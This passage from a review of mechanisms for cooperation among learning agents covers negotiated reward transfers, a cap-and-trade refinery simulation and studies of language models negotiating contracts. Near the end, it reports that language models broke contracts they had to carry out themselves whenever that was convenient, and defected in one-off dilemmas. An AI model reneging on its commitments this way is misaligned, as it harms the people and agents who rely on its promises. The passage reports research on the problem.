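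In each game, however, the designers had already chosen which actions would trigger a transfer of reward. In Cleanup, the trigger was each piece of waste removed, and the agents negotiated only the size of the transfer, from 0 to 0.2. In a traffic game, an ambulance could transfer reward to the cars ahead of it for holding back. The agents did not have to discover which actions affected others, and that may be the hardest part in a new environment. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest learning this as a way to scale up the method.

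### Trading permits

Ng and colleagues simulate two oil refineries that trade pollution permits instead of negotiating over each other's actions. In this system, known as cap and trade, an authority fixes total pollution and the market determines who may pollute. The authority auctions the 15,000 permits in five equal lots. Refinery 2 emits twice as much as refinery 1 for the same output.

When both refineries simply bid what each lot was worth to them, the cleaner one won 9,000 permits and made 55 million litres of fuel, compared with 42 million for the other. But it earned only $3.1 million, compared with $5.3 million, because it won the expensive first lot. The average price of a permit depended heavily on how the refineries bid:

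| Bidding | Average permit price |
|---|---|
| Each bids what the permits are worth to it | About $750 |
| Each learns to maximise its own profit | $100 |
| Both learn to maximise their joint profit | $0 |
| Each learns to maximise its profit minus the other's | About $550 |

None of these prices reflects the assumed harm of $190 a ton, because the people harmed by the pollution do not bid. A charge of $190 a ton would have led the refineries to emit nearly twice as much as the cap allows. If $190 is the right figure, the cap is too strict, but the authority cannot learn this from the auction. Trading can allocate a fixed amount of pollution efficiently, but the amount has to be chosen separately.

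### Language models as negotiators

Language-model agents can write and discuss contracts in ordinary words, so their designers don't have to reduce each contract to one number. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four ways of encouraging cooperation among six models: repeating the game, letting players see each other's past behaviour, delegating to a mediator, and signing contracts with payments that depend on actions. Without any of these, the models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas. Contracts and mediation worked best. Repeating the game produced far less cooperation when the models kept meeting new partners.

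Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common. This selection pressure increased cooperation when one of the four mechanisms was in place. The result is encouraging for the Coasean approach because it suggests that contracts can work even if the agents are not kind.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a board game where two players often need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. A player can promise to supply chips for the other's later moves and then fail to do so. Before playing, the models could negotiate a contract that the game would enforce. Some contracts covered particular squares, either as computer code or as a conversation that another model interpreted. Others divided the points for reaching the goal, so a player who needed help could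 offer points in return. The paper found that contracts could improve on ordinary trading, but the models did poorly in games where only one player needed the other.

Enforcement seems to matter a great deal. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models had to carry out their own contracts and broke them when it was convenient. They also negotiated worse deals than a simple rule that made gradual concessions, and left out conditions that ordinary language would have let them include. Telling them not to break contracts, or having them deal with each other repeatedly, made them more reliable but often substantially reduced what they earned.
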